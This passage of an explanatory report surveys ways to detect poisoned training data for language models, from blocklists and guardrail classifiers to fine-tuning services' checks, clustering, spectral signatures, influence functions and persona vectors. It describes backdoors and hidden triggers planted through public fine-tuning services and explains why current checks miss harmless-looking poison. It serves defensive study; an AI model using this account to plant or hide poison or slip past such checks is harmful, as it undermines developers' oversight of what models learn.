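A developer could respond by blocking more words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), an audit of C4, provides the best record of the drawbacks. C4's blocklist was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. The auditors rebuilt the corpus without the list so they could examine the pages it had removed.

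The list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, probably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word. The auditors grouped a random sample of 100,000 removed documents by subject. Only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics.

The list also affected some groups more than others. It was more likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation than those that mentioned race or ethnicity. In a small sample of removed documents, 36% of those containing the word "gay" and 22% of those containing "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The dialect rates are approximate because the auditors used a model trained on tweets to estimate each document's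 dialect.

*From Data to Device* (2026) describes the keyword list as an optional part of C4's pipeline, but the list can reject pages for odd reasons. When *Anti-AI in the Wild* generated test pages from nineteenth-century scientific prose, the list rejected about half of them for discussing sexual selection, Darwin's theory of how animals compete for mates.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build web corpora. They point out that hateful and lewd text can be written without any of the listed words, and that the meaning of a listed word depends on who uses it and where. The case for a longer list is even weaker against Marrowby, because the only words its articles share are about tea and lighthouses.

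## What do guardrail services check before training, and how?

A guardrail classifier is a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a list of harm categories. It can often tell a threat from a newspaper report of that threat, whereas a keyword filter flags both if they contain a listed word. Meta introduced a well-known guardrail classifier in *Llama Guard* (2023) to safeguard the inputs and outputs of conversations between people and AI systems. Developers and fine-tuning services also run such classifiers on training data to filter out harmful examples.

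Filtering training data with a classifier can remove a lot of openly harmful text, including some poison. It is much less effective against poison that contains nothing harmful, because the classifier labels what a passage contains and does not predict what a model would learn from it.

### From a list of harms to a decision

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains how to use Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model. The developer puts the text into a prompt with a list of harm categories and a request to assess only the last message. The model outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that the message violates. To check a fine-tuning example, the developer enters its instruction as the user's message and its response as the assistant's. The model assesses only the response, with the instruction as context, so checking the instruction takes a second run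 without the response.

The standard list has 14 categories. Many concern crimes, weapons, hate, self-harm and sexual content. Others cover defamation, privacy, intellectual property, false information about how elections work, and abuse of a code interpreter (a tool that runs code for a chatbot). Developers can rewrite the descriptions or add their own categories.

A one-word answer does not show how close the decision was. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the model card for an earlier version, describes how to get a score instead. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every possible token a number, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The score is the probability that the first token is "unsafe". If "safe" and "unsafe" are the only likely tokens, this is about

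p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(a − b))

where a is the logit for "safe" and b the logit for "unsafe". With a = 3 and b = 1, the score is 1 / (1 + e²), or about 0.12. A developer who flags everything above 0.5 would keep the example, while one who flags everything above 0.1 would remove it. Some other classifiers give each category its own score, so a developer can be strict about weapons and lenient about swearing.

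On Meta's own test of English responses, Llama Guard 3 caught 93.1% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 4.0% of the harmless ones. Of the responses it flagged, 94.7% were harmful, which implies that over 40% of the test responses were harmful. With the same error rates, only about 19% of flagged responses would be harmful in a fine-tuning set where 1% of all responses are. Llama Guard 3 caught fewer harmful responses in other languages (80.5%), and it wrongly flagged 17.6% of harmless responses that involved tools such as web search.

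A fine-tuning service then needs a rule for when to reject the whole file. If it rejected every file with a single flagged example, a file of 100 harmless examples would have about a 98% chance of being rejected at a 4% false positive rate. The rate on ordinary data is probably lower, since developers tend to put difficult cases in their tests, but the service still has to tolerate some flagged examples.

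If the service tolerates a fixed share of flagged examples, the check becomes weaker as files grow. A 1% limit allows 10 flagged examples in a file of 1,000, but 1,000 in a file of 100,000. Souly and colleagues needed no more than 90 poisoned examples to make their backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo work 80% of the time. A limit set as a fixed number avoids this problem, but false alarms increase with file size, so almost every large file would fail.

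### Harmless text can still be poison

The table compares several kinds of poison with Meta's categories. The last column follows from the category definitions, not from a test.

| Poisoned training example | Closest category | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A request for help with a violent crime, followed by detailed help | Violent crimes | Flagged |
| A false, damaging claim about a living politician | Defamation | Flagged only if the classifier can recognise the claim as false |
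| False medical advice | Specialised advice | May be flagged, but so may correct advice |
| Working code with a security flaw | None; the code category covers attacks on the interpreter | Passed |
| An English question answered in German | None | Passed |
| A travel article in which someone enjoys Marrowby tea | None | Passed |

The classifier is most useful in the first case. Fine-tuning services also have the most reason to worry about that case, because a customer who wants to remove a model's refusals may upload many examples like it. False claims are harder for the classifier to detect. Meta warns that judging defamation, intellectual property and elections may require current factual knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where mistakes in those categories would be serious.

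Some of the data that changed models in earlier experiments would match none of the classifier's categories. The outdated bird names that made a model answer as if it were the nineteenth century are harmless, as are the lists of numbers written by a model with a preference for owls. A more accurate classifier would not catch this data, because "safe" is the correct label for each example.

Developers can add a category, but they would need to know what the poison was to describe it. A broad category such as "covert advertising" might catch some of the lighthouse articles, but it would also catch many legitimate travel articles that name a hotel or a restaurant, and the developer couldn't tell which flagged articles belonged to a campaign. A guardrail classifier checks each example separately, so it cannot detect that several hundred lighthouse articles mention the same tea.

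Harmful text is also not necessarily poison. Film scripts, war reporting and court judgments contain violence, but nobody wrote them to change a model. Developers who want to build a classifier for hateful comments need hateful comments to train it on. A service that removes all harmful text therefore removes useful data and still misses poison that looks harmless.

### Microsoft's two checks

Microsoft's Azure cloud lets customers fine-tune OpenAI models on their own data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two automatic checks for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Before training, Azure scans the uploaded data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate, a category that also covers fairness. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and Azure tells the customer which types of harm it found.

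The second check comes after training but before the customer can use the model. Azure simulates conversations with the model and measures how often the model gives harmful answers in the same four categories. If the rate is too high, Azure blocks the model. Microsoft sets the thresholds for both checks, and customers cannot change them. Microsoft keeps only the final verdict on the model and does not charge for a job that fails either check.

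Testing the finished model is also sensible, because it measures what the model learned, which a check of the data can only predict. If 500 individually mild examples together made a model encourage self-harm, testing the model might reveal it when the data check had not. But the test has to provoke the behaviour. With a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted in a Llama model, a tester who did not know the trigger would see only refusals.

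The test conversations may also be too ordinary to trigger misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on mixtures containing insecure code were misaligned mainly when a prompt resembled that code. Adding more conversations about violence and hate also would not show that a model recommends Marrowby tea, since that is not one of the four harms.

Two customers' posts on Microsoft's forum illustrate a drawback of the first check, though neither gives enough information for an outsider to judge the data. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) reported that a job had failed with the message "violence (70)", although the flagged examples were essential to the organisation's classifier. Microsoft had already allowed the organisation to change the content filters on models in use, but this did not affect the check on training data.

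In the other post, *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, a customer used OpenAI's public moderation tool to remove flagged conversations and found that Azure still refused the rest. The data included passages from films and television programmes. The customer complained that Azure did not identify the offending rows, though the error message that Ayala quoted had a place for line numbers.

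### OpenAI's checks

OpenAI has also checked both the data and the finished model. In 2023, *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* announced that the company would run training files through its Moderation API, the public tool that the Azure customer used, and a second moderation system powered by GPT-4. The purpose was to preserve the original model's safety features, which mainly means stopping customers from training away its refusals. This is a narrower aim than stopping poisoning.

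OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the test of the finished model. The test covers 13 categories, including hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence, illicit advice, propaganda and sensitive data. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many of its answers in any category fail. Customers can see which categories caused the problem, and OpenAI suggests using this information to improve the training data, but dishonest customers receive this feedback too.

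None of the 13 categories covers insecure code, a preference for one brand, or hidden triggers. Souly and colleagues planted their language-switching backdoor through OpenAI's public service, so the checks did not prevent it. Answering a question in German breaks no safety rule, so the checks were unlikely to flag it. The same OpenAI guide advises customers to start with 50 well-made examples, which is about the number of poisoned examples used for this backdoor.

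Several customers have reported that OpenAI rejected fine-tuning files that had passed its public moderation tool. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* describes a file that was run through the tool line by line, with almost nothing flagged. The fine-tuning job still failed, supposedly because the file contained "too many examples" that violated OpenAI's policies or tried to make the model produce outputs that did. *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files* reports a similar problem with a dataset of user messages. OpenAI did not confirm these accounts in the posts, and the customers did not publish their full datasets.

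According to *Fine-tuning blocked*, the service accepted a third customer's file for GPT-3.5 but refused the same file for GPT-4.1, its smaller versions and all the GPT-4o models. The customer had checked the file with the public tool, which flagged nothing even at the extremely strict threshold of 0.001. Another customer replied that OpenAI had blocked their dataset a month after they prepared it.

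The GPT-4 system that OpenAI announced in 2023 could explain all these reports, since customers can't run it themselves. The wording of the error message suggests that OpenAI judges the file as a whole. If so, a customer who checks one line at a time would get a different result. Some of the files may also have actually broken the rules, since the only evidence that they were clean is the customers' word.

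The backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo may not show how well the check works on newer models if the check is stricter for them. But researchers studying emergent misalignment trained both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code. Unless OpenAI made exceptions for them, its checks on newer models let insecure code through as well.

An advantage of a private check over a public one is that nobody can test a dataset on it without uploading the file and leaving a record. But keeping the check private also prevents honest customers from finding out which examples to change.

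### The end of OpenAI's service

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in three stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost the ability to start one. On 2 July 2026, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it too. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo's retirement for 23 October 2026.

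The closure greatly restricts one route for malicious uploaders. It also shifts responsibility for checking data to customers who switch to fine-tuning an open model on rented computers. Without OpenAI's automatic checks, they would have to choose a guardrail classifier, set its threshold and decide what to do with flagged files.

### Amazon and Google

Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes poisoning more fully than Microsoft or OpenAI do in their accounts of these checks. AWS's *Security considerations for data in generative AI* explains that an attacker may put malicious content into a public or fine-tuning dataset, which may create a hidden trigger phrase. It advises customers to vet their data, prefer reputable sources, filter out anomalies, keep earlier versions of the data, and watch the model's output for sudden changes. It also mentions organisations that poison a copy of their own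 data to see how the model behaves and improve their filters.

The customer has to do all of this. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* likewise lists poisoning among the risks of fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running and customising models. The remedies are mainly encryption, restricted access, private networks, activity logs and Macie, which finds sensitive data such as personal details. These measures can stop an intruder from altering a training file, but they would not help if the file was already poisoned when the customer downloaded it from a public website. AWS's *Security*, a set of design principles, also includes filtering training data, but as part of a general recommendation about protecting data.

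AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automatic classifiers that look for harmful content in users' inputs and the model's outputs. AWS may apply them to fine-tuned models too. No person reviews the text. AWS also mentions automated tests that can cause a fine-tuning job to fail if the model's responses conflict with the original model provider's terms. Unlike Microsoft, AWS may charge for the failed job.

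Bedrock's documents do not describe a scan of training files like the one on Azure. AWS's *How do I resolve errors when I fine-tune models on Amazon Bedrock?* lists problems with permissions, regions and file formats, but no error for harmful content. AWS could have an undocumented check, though customers would presumably have noticed when their jobs failed.

Google's documented safeguards also focus on models in use. *Safety and content filters* describes filters that block harmful prompts to Gemini models and harmful outputs from them. Google notes that these filters do not directly influence the model's behaviour, so they would leave a backdoor in place. *Abuse monitoring* describes automated classifiers that look for violations of Google's rules, and states that Google may log customers' prompts when it needs to investigate. For training data, *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for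 Gemini models* sets out the required file format and refers to size limits, requirements that a correctly formatted file of lighthouse articles would satisfy.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Developers have achieved measurable results in pre-training by using classifiers to remove a particular kind of content. IBM's *Purifying AI* describes filters for hate, abuse and profanity, which developers often apply while the volume of raw data is still large. IBM also describes using the same classifier later to reward a model for answers without such language.

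Other filters remove dangerous information. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (August 2025), Anthropic used classifiers to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch without it. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score about 25%, so filtering cut the model's margin over guessing by roughly a third. The model's useful abilities did not noticeably decline.

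O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) went further with biological threats in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered the data in stages, so that the classifier that needed more compute did not have to process every document, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining text. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not fall. They could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt.

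This result matters for one form of poisoning, in which a customer trains away a model's refusals. The customer gains less if the model never learned the dangerous material it would have refused to provide. But the result does not help detect poison, and a similar classifier might fail to find poison even though this one removed dangerous knowledge.

Developers who filter out weapons knowledge know the subject in advance, so they can describe it, collect examples to train a classifier, and test the model on it after training. A developer looking for poison doesn't know the subject, which could be tea, insecure code or German, and testing the model afterwards is of little use without knowing the trigger.

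A poisoner also has a reason to disguise text from a filter, unlike a virologist who publishes a paper.

Partial filtering is also less effective against poison. A model will probably know less about a weapon if a filter removes 90% of the text about it, but if a filter removes 90% of a large batch of poisoned documents, the rest may still be enough to teach the model the behaviour the attacker wants.

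### A classifier built to find poison

NVIDIA's NeMo Curator, software for preparing training data, includes a classifier that looks specifically for poisoning and an ordinary guardrail classifier called Aegis. According to NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.stages.text.classifiers.aegis*, Aegis is a version of the original Llama Guard that NVIDIA trained further on its own safety dataset, which covers 13 categories of risk. Developers can use it to label documents and keep only those in chosen categories. By default, it processes only the first 6,000 characters of a document (about 1,000 words), so it would miss a poisoned comment below a long article unless the developer raised the limit.

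Instruction Data Guard, the classifier for poisoning, uses Aegis in a different way. NVIDIA's *NemoCurator Instruction Data Guard*, its model card, includes the code, which works in these steps:

1. The developer writes a fine-tuning example as a single piece of text, with the instruction first, then any additional input, then the response.
2. Aegis processes this text without its usual list of harms. Each of its layers represents every token as 4,096 numbers.
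3. The code takes the 4,096 numbers for the final token from the last layer. These can reflect the whole example, because each token's numbers depend on the tokens before it.
4. A separate network with four layers reduces the 4,096 numbers to 2,000, then to 500 and finally to one number, z. Its first layer keeps the number of values at 4,096.
5. The code converts z into a score between 0 and 1.

The last step uses the same kind of formula as Llama Guard's probability:

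score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

NVIDIA's sample is a harmless question about driving from San Diego to Phoenix through Nevada, with a correct answer. Its score is 0.011, which corresponds to a z of about −4.5; a z of 0 would give 0.5. The four-layer network has about 26 million parameters, while Aegis, the model that supplies its input, has 7 billion, so nearly all the computing goes into running Aegis.

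NVIDIA trained the classifier, a small network, on a dataset of instructions and responses and on poisoned versions of such data, so it could learn any feature of the 4,096 numbers that separates the two. The classifier never uses Aegis's verdict of safe or unsafe. The model card cites *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, which used a similar network to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true.

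This design avoids part of the mismatch, because an example can score high without being harmful. A response that doesn't fit its instruction, or an odd phrase in an otherwise normal request, might leave a recognisable pattern in the numbers. But the network still scores one example at a time, so it could flag the rhyming answers to "before the weekend" requests only if they resembled the attacks in its training data.

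NVIDIA tests the classifier on attacks it was trained on and attacks it had never seen. For each attack, NVIDIA measures recall at a high specificity, such as 95%, which means the classifier wrongly flags 5% of clean examples. To succeed, the classifier must reach an "acceptable" recall, which NVIDIA defines as high enough to find at least several of the poisoned examples.

A standard that low seems reasonable given how NVIDIA expects people to use the scores. It recommends reading 3 to 20 randomly chosen examples from those the classifier flags, looking for a pattern that might reveal the trigger, and using that pattern to clean the dataset. If reviewers find the trigger, they can search for it and remove every example that contains it, including those the classifier missed. NVIDIA warns that false positives are normal and that the classifier should not be the only filter.

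Whether this works depends on the classifier's recall. Suppose a dataset has 9,900 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones. With 95% specificity and 20% recall, the classifier flags 495 clean examples and 20 poisoned ones. A reviewer who reads 20 of these 515 at random has only about an 18% chance of seeing at least two poisoned examples, the minimum needed to notice a pattern. With 80% recall, the chance is about 79%. Even then, the reviewer might miss a trigger made of ordinary words, because the examples share many ordinary words anyway.

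The model card gives no recall figures for known or unknown attacks. NVIDIA's documentation claims "strong zero-shot detection capabilities on novel attacks", meaning attacks absent from the training data, but gives no numbers either. It also recommends the classifier only for English instructions and responses. A developer therefore needs independent tests to know how much poison the classifier would catch, and has no reason to expect the same performance on web pages or other languages.

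### Claims from security vendors

Other companies sell data-cleaning products that they say reduce the risk of poisoning. For example, BigID's *AI Data Cleansing Solution Brief* says that automatically cleansing data before it reaches an AI system lowers the risk of "model poisoning". The cleansing it describes finds sensitive information, such as personal details, and removes or replaces it.

That is useful for privacy, and removing unnecessary data may also remove some poison by chance. But Marrowby's articles, insecure code and false medical advice contain no personal details. A vendor could support the claim by mixing a known number of poisoned examples into clean data and reporting the product's recall and false positive rate. Without these figures, a buyer can't tell whether the product detects poisoning or only removes private information.

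## Which methods look for poisoning across a whole dataset?

A guardrail classifier would pass each of Marrowby's lighthouse articles, but together the articles form a pattern that a developer can measure. Dataset-level checks look for such patterns. Some only count words, while others compare how a model processes each example internally. The checks also differ in what the developer must know beforehand, such as how much poison to expect or what behaviour it causes.

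### Counting words

The simplest check compares how often each word occurs in the suspect data and in a clean reference set:

score = log (rate in the suspect data / rate in the reference set)

Suppose "lighthouse" occurs 400 times per million words in a new collection of travel articles, and 20 times per million in an older collection that the developer trusts. The ratio is 20, and its natural logarithm is about 3.0. Like the lift of the rhyming answers, this score shows that a word is unusually frequent, but not why. The new collection may cover more coastline. A word that never occurs in the reference set, such as "Marrowby", would make the ratio infinite, so developers add a small constant to the counts. The names of newly elected politicians and new phones will also score highly.

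A developer without a clean reference set can compare parts of the suspect data with each other. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, did this with film reviews labelled positive or negative. In the attack they studied, the poisoner adds an ordinary word to some of the positive reviews and leaves the labels alone, so the model learns to associate the word with praise. To find the word, the team discarded very common words such as "and", then compared each remaining word's rate in positive reviews with its rate in negative ones. They inserted the words most skewed towards positive reviews into the negative training reviews and counted how many of those reviews the trained model classified as positive. A defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so the check has to be repeated with the labels swapped.

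When 5% of the positive reviews contained the trigger, it scored 2.71, the highest of any word, and the next word scored 2.34. If these scores are natural logarithms, the trigger was about 15 times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, and the next word about 10 times. The gap is small, probably because some ordinary words of praise are also rare in negative reviews. Inserting the candidate words into the negative training reviews distinguished the trigger more clearly. The trigger made the poisoned model classify 91% of those reviews as positive, compared with 0.1% for a model trained on clean data. The other candidate words had much less effect.

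The method worked here on a small model with 80 million parameters and only two possible answers. It is harder to apply to ordinary fine-tuning data, where a developer would first have to sort free-form responses into groups. Inserting single words could also miss a trigger phrase. In another of the team's tests, a three-word trigger worked on 99% of reviews, but one of its words alone worked on only 21%. Testing combinations would take far more computation, because 100 candidate words form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. If the trigger is a writing style, there may be no particular word to count.

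### Clusters and outliers

A neural network turns each example into a vector, or list of numbers, and poisoned examples that share few words may still have similar vectors. Two methods from 2018 search these vectors for groups and outliers. The original tests were mainly on image classifiers.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, started from the observation that a model can give two examples the same label for different reasons. It may label one review negative because it is full of complaints, and another because it contains the trigger. Their method has five steps:

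1. Train the model on the suspect data.
2. Record the activity of its last hidden layer for each example.
3. Sort the resulting vectors by label, and reduce them to fewer dimensions.
4. Split the vectors for each label into two clusters around two centres.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is necessary because the method always produces two clusters, even from clean data. In the team's tests, clean data split roughly in half, whereas over 99% of the poison ended up in a cluster apart from the legitimate examples. A cluster with only a tenth of a label's examples is therefore suspicious. The team also measured how well separated the clusters were, using the silhouette score:

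silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Each example's silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance from the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance from the other cluster. If a is 2 and b is 8, the score is 0.75. If a is 4.6 and b is 5, the score is 0.08, and the two clusters are probably one group cut in half. The team suggests suspecting poison when the average score is above roughly 0.10 to 0.15. A slower test is to retrain the model without the suspect cluster and use it to label the removed examples. If it labels most of the removed "negative" reviews positive, those reviews are probably poisoned.

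Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used the same kind of vectors without dividing them into clusters. For each label, they found the direction in which the vectors vary most. If the poison is far enough from the clean data, it causes much of that variation. Each example's score is

score = ((r − μ) · v)²

where r is the example's vector, μ is the average vector for that label, and v is the top singular vector, which has length 1 and points in the direction of greatest variation. The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model.

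Suppose four clean examples have the vectors (4, 0), (0, 4), (3, 1) and (1, 3), and two poisoned examples both have the vector (5, 5). The average is (3, 3). The vectors vary most along the diagonal, so v = (1, 1)/√2.

| Example | Vector minus average | Squared distance from average | Spectral score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, −3) | 10 | 2 |
| Clean | (−3, 1) | 10 | 2 |
| Clean | (0, −2) | 4 | 2 |
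| Clean | (−2, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| Poisoned (two) | (2, 2) | 8 | 8 |

Removing the two examples farthest from the average would discard two clean examples and keep both poisoned ones, which the spectral score correctly identifies.

The method stops working if only one example is poisoned. The vectors then vary most along the other diagonal, so v = (1, −1)/√2. The poisoned example scores 0 and the clean ones score 8, 8, 2 and 2, so the developer removes clean data first.

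Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which the method works:

D² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here D is the distance between the average clean vector and the average poisoned one, ε is the share of examples that are poisoned, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. To guarantee that the method succeeds, D must be at least 11 times σ when 5% of the examples are poisoned, 24 times σ at 1%, and 110 times σ at 0.05%. That last share is 50 examples in 100,000, and Souly and colleagues needed about that many examples for their language-switching backdoor. The method may still succeed at shorter distances.

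In the team's image tests, adding 250 poisoned images to the 5,000 for one label gave the attack a success rate of about 90%. Removing the highest-scoring images and retraining brought the rate to within one percentage point of a clean model's. The developer has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the method removes one and a half times that many from every label. With a limit of 250, it would remove 375 images from each label, even labels that nobody had poisoned, and at least 125 of those 375 would be clean.

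Clustering can fail when the trigger is subtle. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a one-pixel trigger, for which the poisoned and clean vectors don't separate well. Tran's tests included single-pixel triggers, so the spectral score may work better on them.

Language models add other difficulties. Instructions and responses have no labels to sort by, and two clusters in a mixed fine-tuning set might just be code and conversation rather than clean and poisoned data. A developer can train on suspect fine-tuning data as a test, but a whole pre-training run is too expensive for that.

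There is little recent evidence on language models. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the spectral method to models of code, where poisoning 1% of the data gave attack success rates of 100%. The two outlier methods that did worse than a security scanner in Improta's tests had a harder task, because the poisoned examples there shared no trigger and so had less in common. *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes experiments in which models learned the link between a trigger and a single target faster than the varied links in clean data, and suggests using this difference to separate poisoned data from clean data. That should work best on a backdoor with one fixed response, and less well on several hundred different articles about tea and lighthouses.

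### Tracing a behaviour back to the data

A developer who already knows about a bad behaviour can look for the examples that caused it. The direct way would be to retrain the model without each example in turn, which is far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model:

influence of x on b = −g(b)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x)

Here x is a training example, and b is an example of the behaviour, such as an answer that recommends Marrowby. The gradient g(x) lists how the model's error on x would change if each parameter increased slightly, and g(b) does the same for b. The Hessian, H, is a table of how the gradients change as the parameters change. A strongly negative result means that training on x makes b more likely.

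For example, suppose the model has two parameters and H has no effect. If g(b) is (2, 1), an article with the gradient (3, 1) has an influence of −7, so it makes the model more likely to recommend Marrowby. An article with the gradient (−1, 2) has an influence of 0.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has 49 quintillion entries, so every practical method approximates it. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested three approximations on two models of about that size. It compared them with representation similarity, a simpler method that ranks training examples by how closely their internal vectors match that of the bad output. The table shows the results for Llama 2. Each figure is the share of the relevant examples that the method found when it could flag only as many examples as were relevant.

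| What the method had to find | Best influence method | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful examples among 40 | 65.5% | 97.9% |
| 20 harmful examples among 80 | 33.8% | 49.7% |
| 20 harmful examples among 250 | 14.3% | 51.3% |
| Examples with the same trigger, one trigger in the data | 76.0% | 99.9% |
| Examples with the same trigger, five triggers in the data | 26.9% | 91.3% |

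The influence methods did only slightly better than chance there, since a random choice would have found 8% of the harmful examples among 250. For an answer about insider trading, they ranked harmless examples about recycling paper and linear regression as the most influential, while representation similarity ranked an example about identity theft highest.

Li and colleagues attribute the poor results to errors in approximating H and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. They also argue that influence functions measure changes in a model's parameters, which may not match changes in its behaviour. However, *IF-GUIDE* (2025) cites several studies in which influence functions outperformed similarity measures. Its approximation, EK-FAC, makes the calculation feasible for models with billions of parameters. The methods in the table did not include EK-FAC, so these results may not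 apply to it.

Results with subtler poison are better than chance but still modest. *f-INE* (2025) presents an influence method that allows for randomness in training. Its tests used LIMA, an instruction dataset, with added examples that made a model more negative about a politician. The 20% of examples that the method ranked highest contained more than 60% of the poisoned ones, compared with 44% for an earlier method, LESS. Deleting that 20% would still leave almost 40% of the poison in the dataset.

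Representation similarity and influence functions both need an example of the bad output, so they suit an investigation more than a routine screen. If a tester happens to catch the model recommending Marrowby in an answer about lighthouses, the developer can use that answer to rank the training articles and look for the rest of the campaign.

Searching from a single example can also give misleading results. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) started from a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. Ordinary influence functions found training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When the team replaced the answer in the formula with a direction inside the model that represented "evil", the search found data about criminality, conspiracy theories and slavery.

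### Directions for traits

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced directions of this kind, which they called persona vectors. To find one, a developer collects responses that show a trait, such as sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), and responses that don't. The direction, v, is the difference between the model's average internal activity on the two groups, much like the steering vectors in the owl experiments.

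The developer can then estimate how a training example would shift the model. Let y be the response in the training data and y′ the model's own response to the same prompt x. The projection difference is

v · [h(x, y) − h(x, y′)]

where h is the model's internal activity. Training moves the model from the answers it would give towards the answers in the data, so the difference between them, measured along v, predicts how the trait will change.

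Suppose one training response scores 3.0 for sycophancy and the model's own response scores 2.9. The training response is very sycophantic, but training on it should change little because the model already behaves that way. If another training response scores 1.5 and the model's own scores 0.3, the difference is 1.2, so training on that example should change the model much more.

A faster method, which Kowal and colleagues call the vector filter, skips y′ and scores only the training response. It can't tell those two cases apart, but it saves the time the model would spend writing its own answers. Kowal and colleagues timed four methods on 1,000 examples. The last column shows these times multiplied by 1,000.

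| Method | 1,000 examples | 1 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | 16 hours |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 39 hours |
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds | 13 days |
| Influence on a direction | 1,170 seconds | 14 days |

The times for the two influence methods don't include approximating and inverting H. At the vector filter's speed, processing the 9.7 billion documents left after deduplication for *Olmo 3* would take about 17 years on the same equipment. A large developer could split the work among thousands of machines, but these methods are much more practical for fine-tuning data.

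To compare the methods' accuracy, the team fine-tuned models on datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the models and had an LLM judge rate how "evil" their answers were. Influence on a direction worked best. The two faster methods also did well when the bad data resembled the trait, as with medical advice, but were unreliable otherwise. On math problems with mistakes in the solutions, the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

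The vector filter did better on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations. Training on all of it raised a model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100, while training on the 5% that the filter rated safest raised it only to 0.8. Both models scored 67 on a test of following instructions. The lower evil score may come partly from training on less data, since the score generally rose with the amount of data.

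Trait directions can reveal harmful effects in data that looks harmless. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary instruction datasets that weaken a model's refusals but that guardrail classifiers don't flag. They calculated a direction from responses that comply with harmful requests and responses that refuse them. Models fine-tuned on the ordinary data still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but had moved towards compliance. The training examples that pushed hardest in that direction weakened refusals the most. They tended to be long answers to open-ended questions, and guardrails have no category for long, helpful answers.

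Averaging over a dataset can also reveal a push that is too weak to see in any single example. Suppose the projection differences in a set of 10,000 examples have a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.05. No single example stands out, but the standard error of the average is 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the average is five standard errors above zero. This check might detect the faint signal in subliminal learning, but only if someone measured the relevant trait, such as a preference for owls.

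The method depends on choosing the right traits. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight directions to compare two ways of writing training data that teaches a model false facts. All eight had identified their traits perfectly in a separate test, but only the sycophancy direction distinguished the two kinds of data for every fact, and even that difference was hard to interpret as a sign of misalignment. The paper concludes that such a detector can't flag a problem nobody has anticipated. For example, a developer with directions for evil, sycophancy and dishonesty would have no reason to add one for a brand of tea.

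The directions can also reflect an LLM judge's mistakes, because researchers commonly use one to decide which responses show the trait. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), two people agreed with the judge on 28 and 29 of 30 pairs of responses for the trait "evil". These pairs were easy to judge, because the judge had scored one response in each pair below 20 and the other above 70.

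### Finding out what the data teaches

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require the developer to name a behaviour first. It works on preference data, in which each prompt has a chosen response and a rejected one. Training on this data makes the model more likely to write responses like the chosen one.

The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Only a few are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a refusal or a passage about religion. The team grouped features that tend to be active together, and grouped pairs of responses on similar subjects. For each combination, they calculated

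Δ = average of (chosen − rejected) inside the group − the same average outside it

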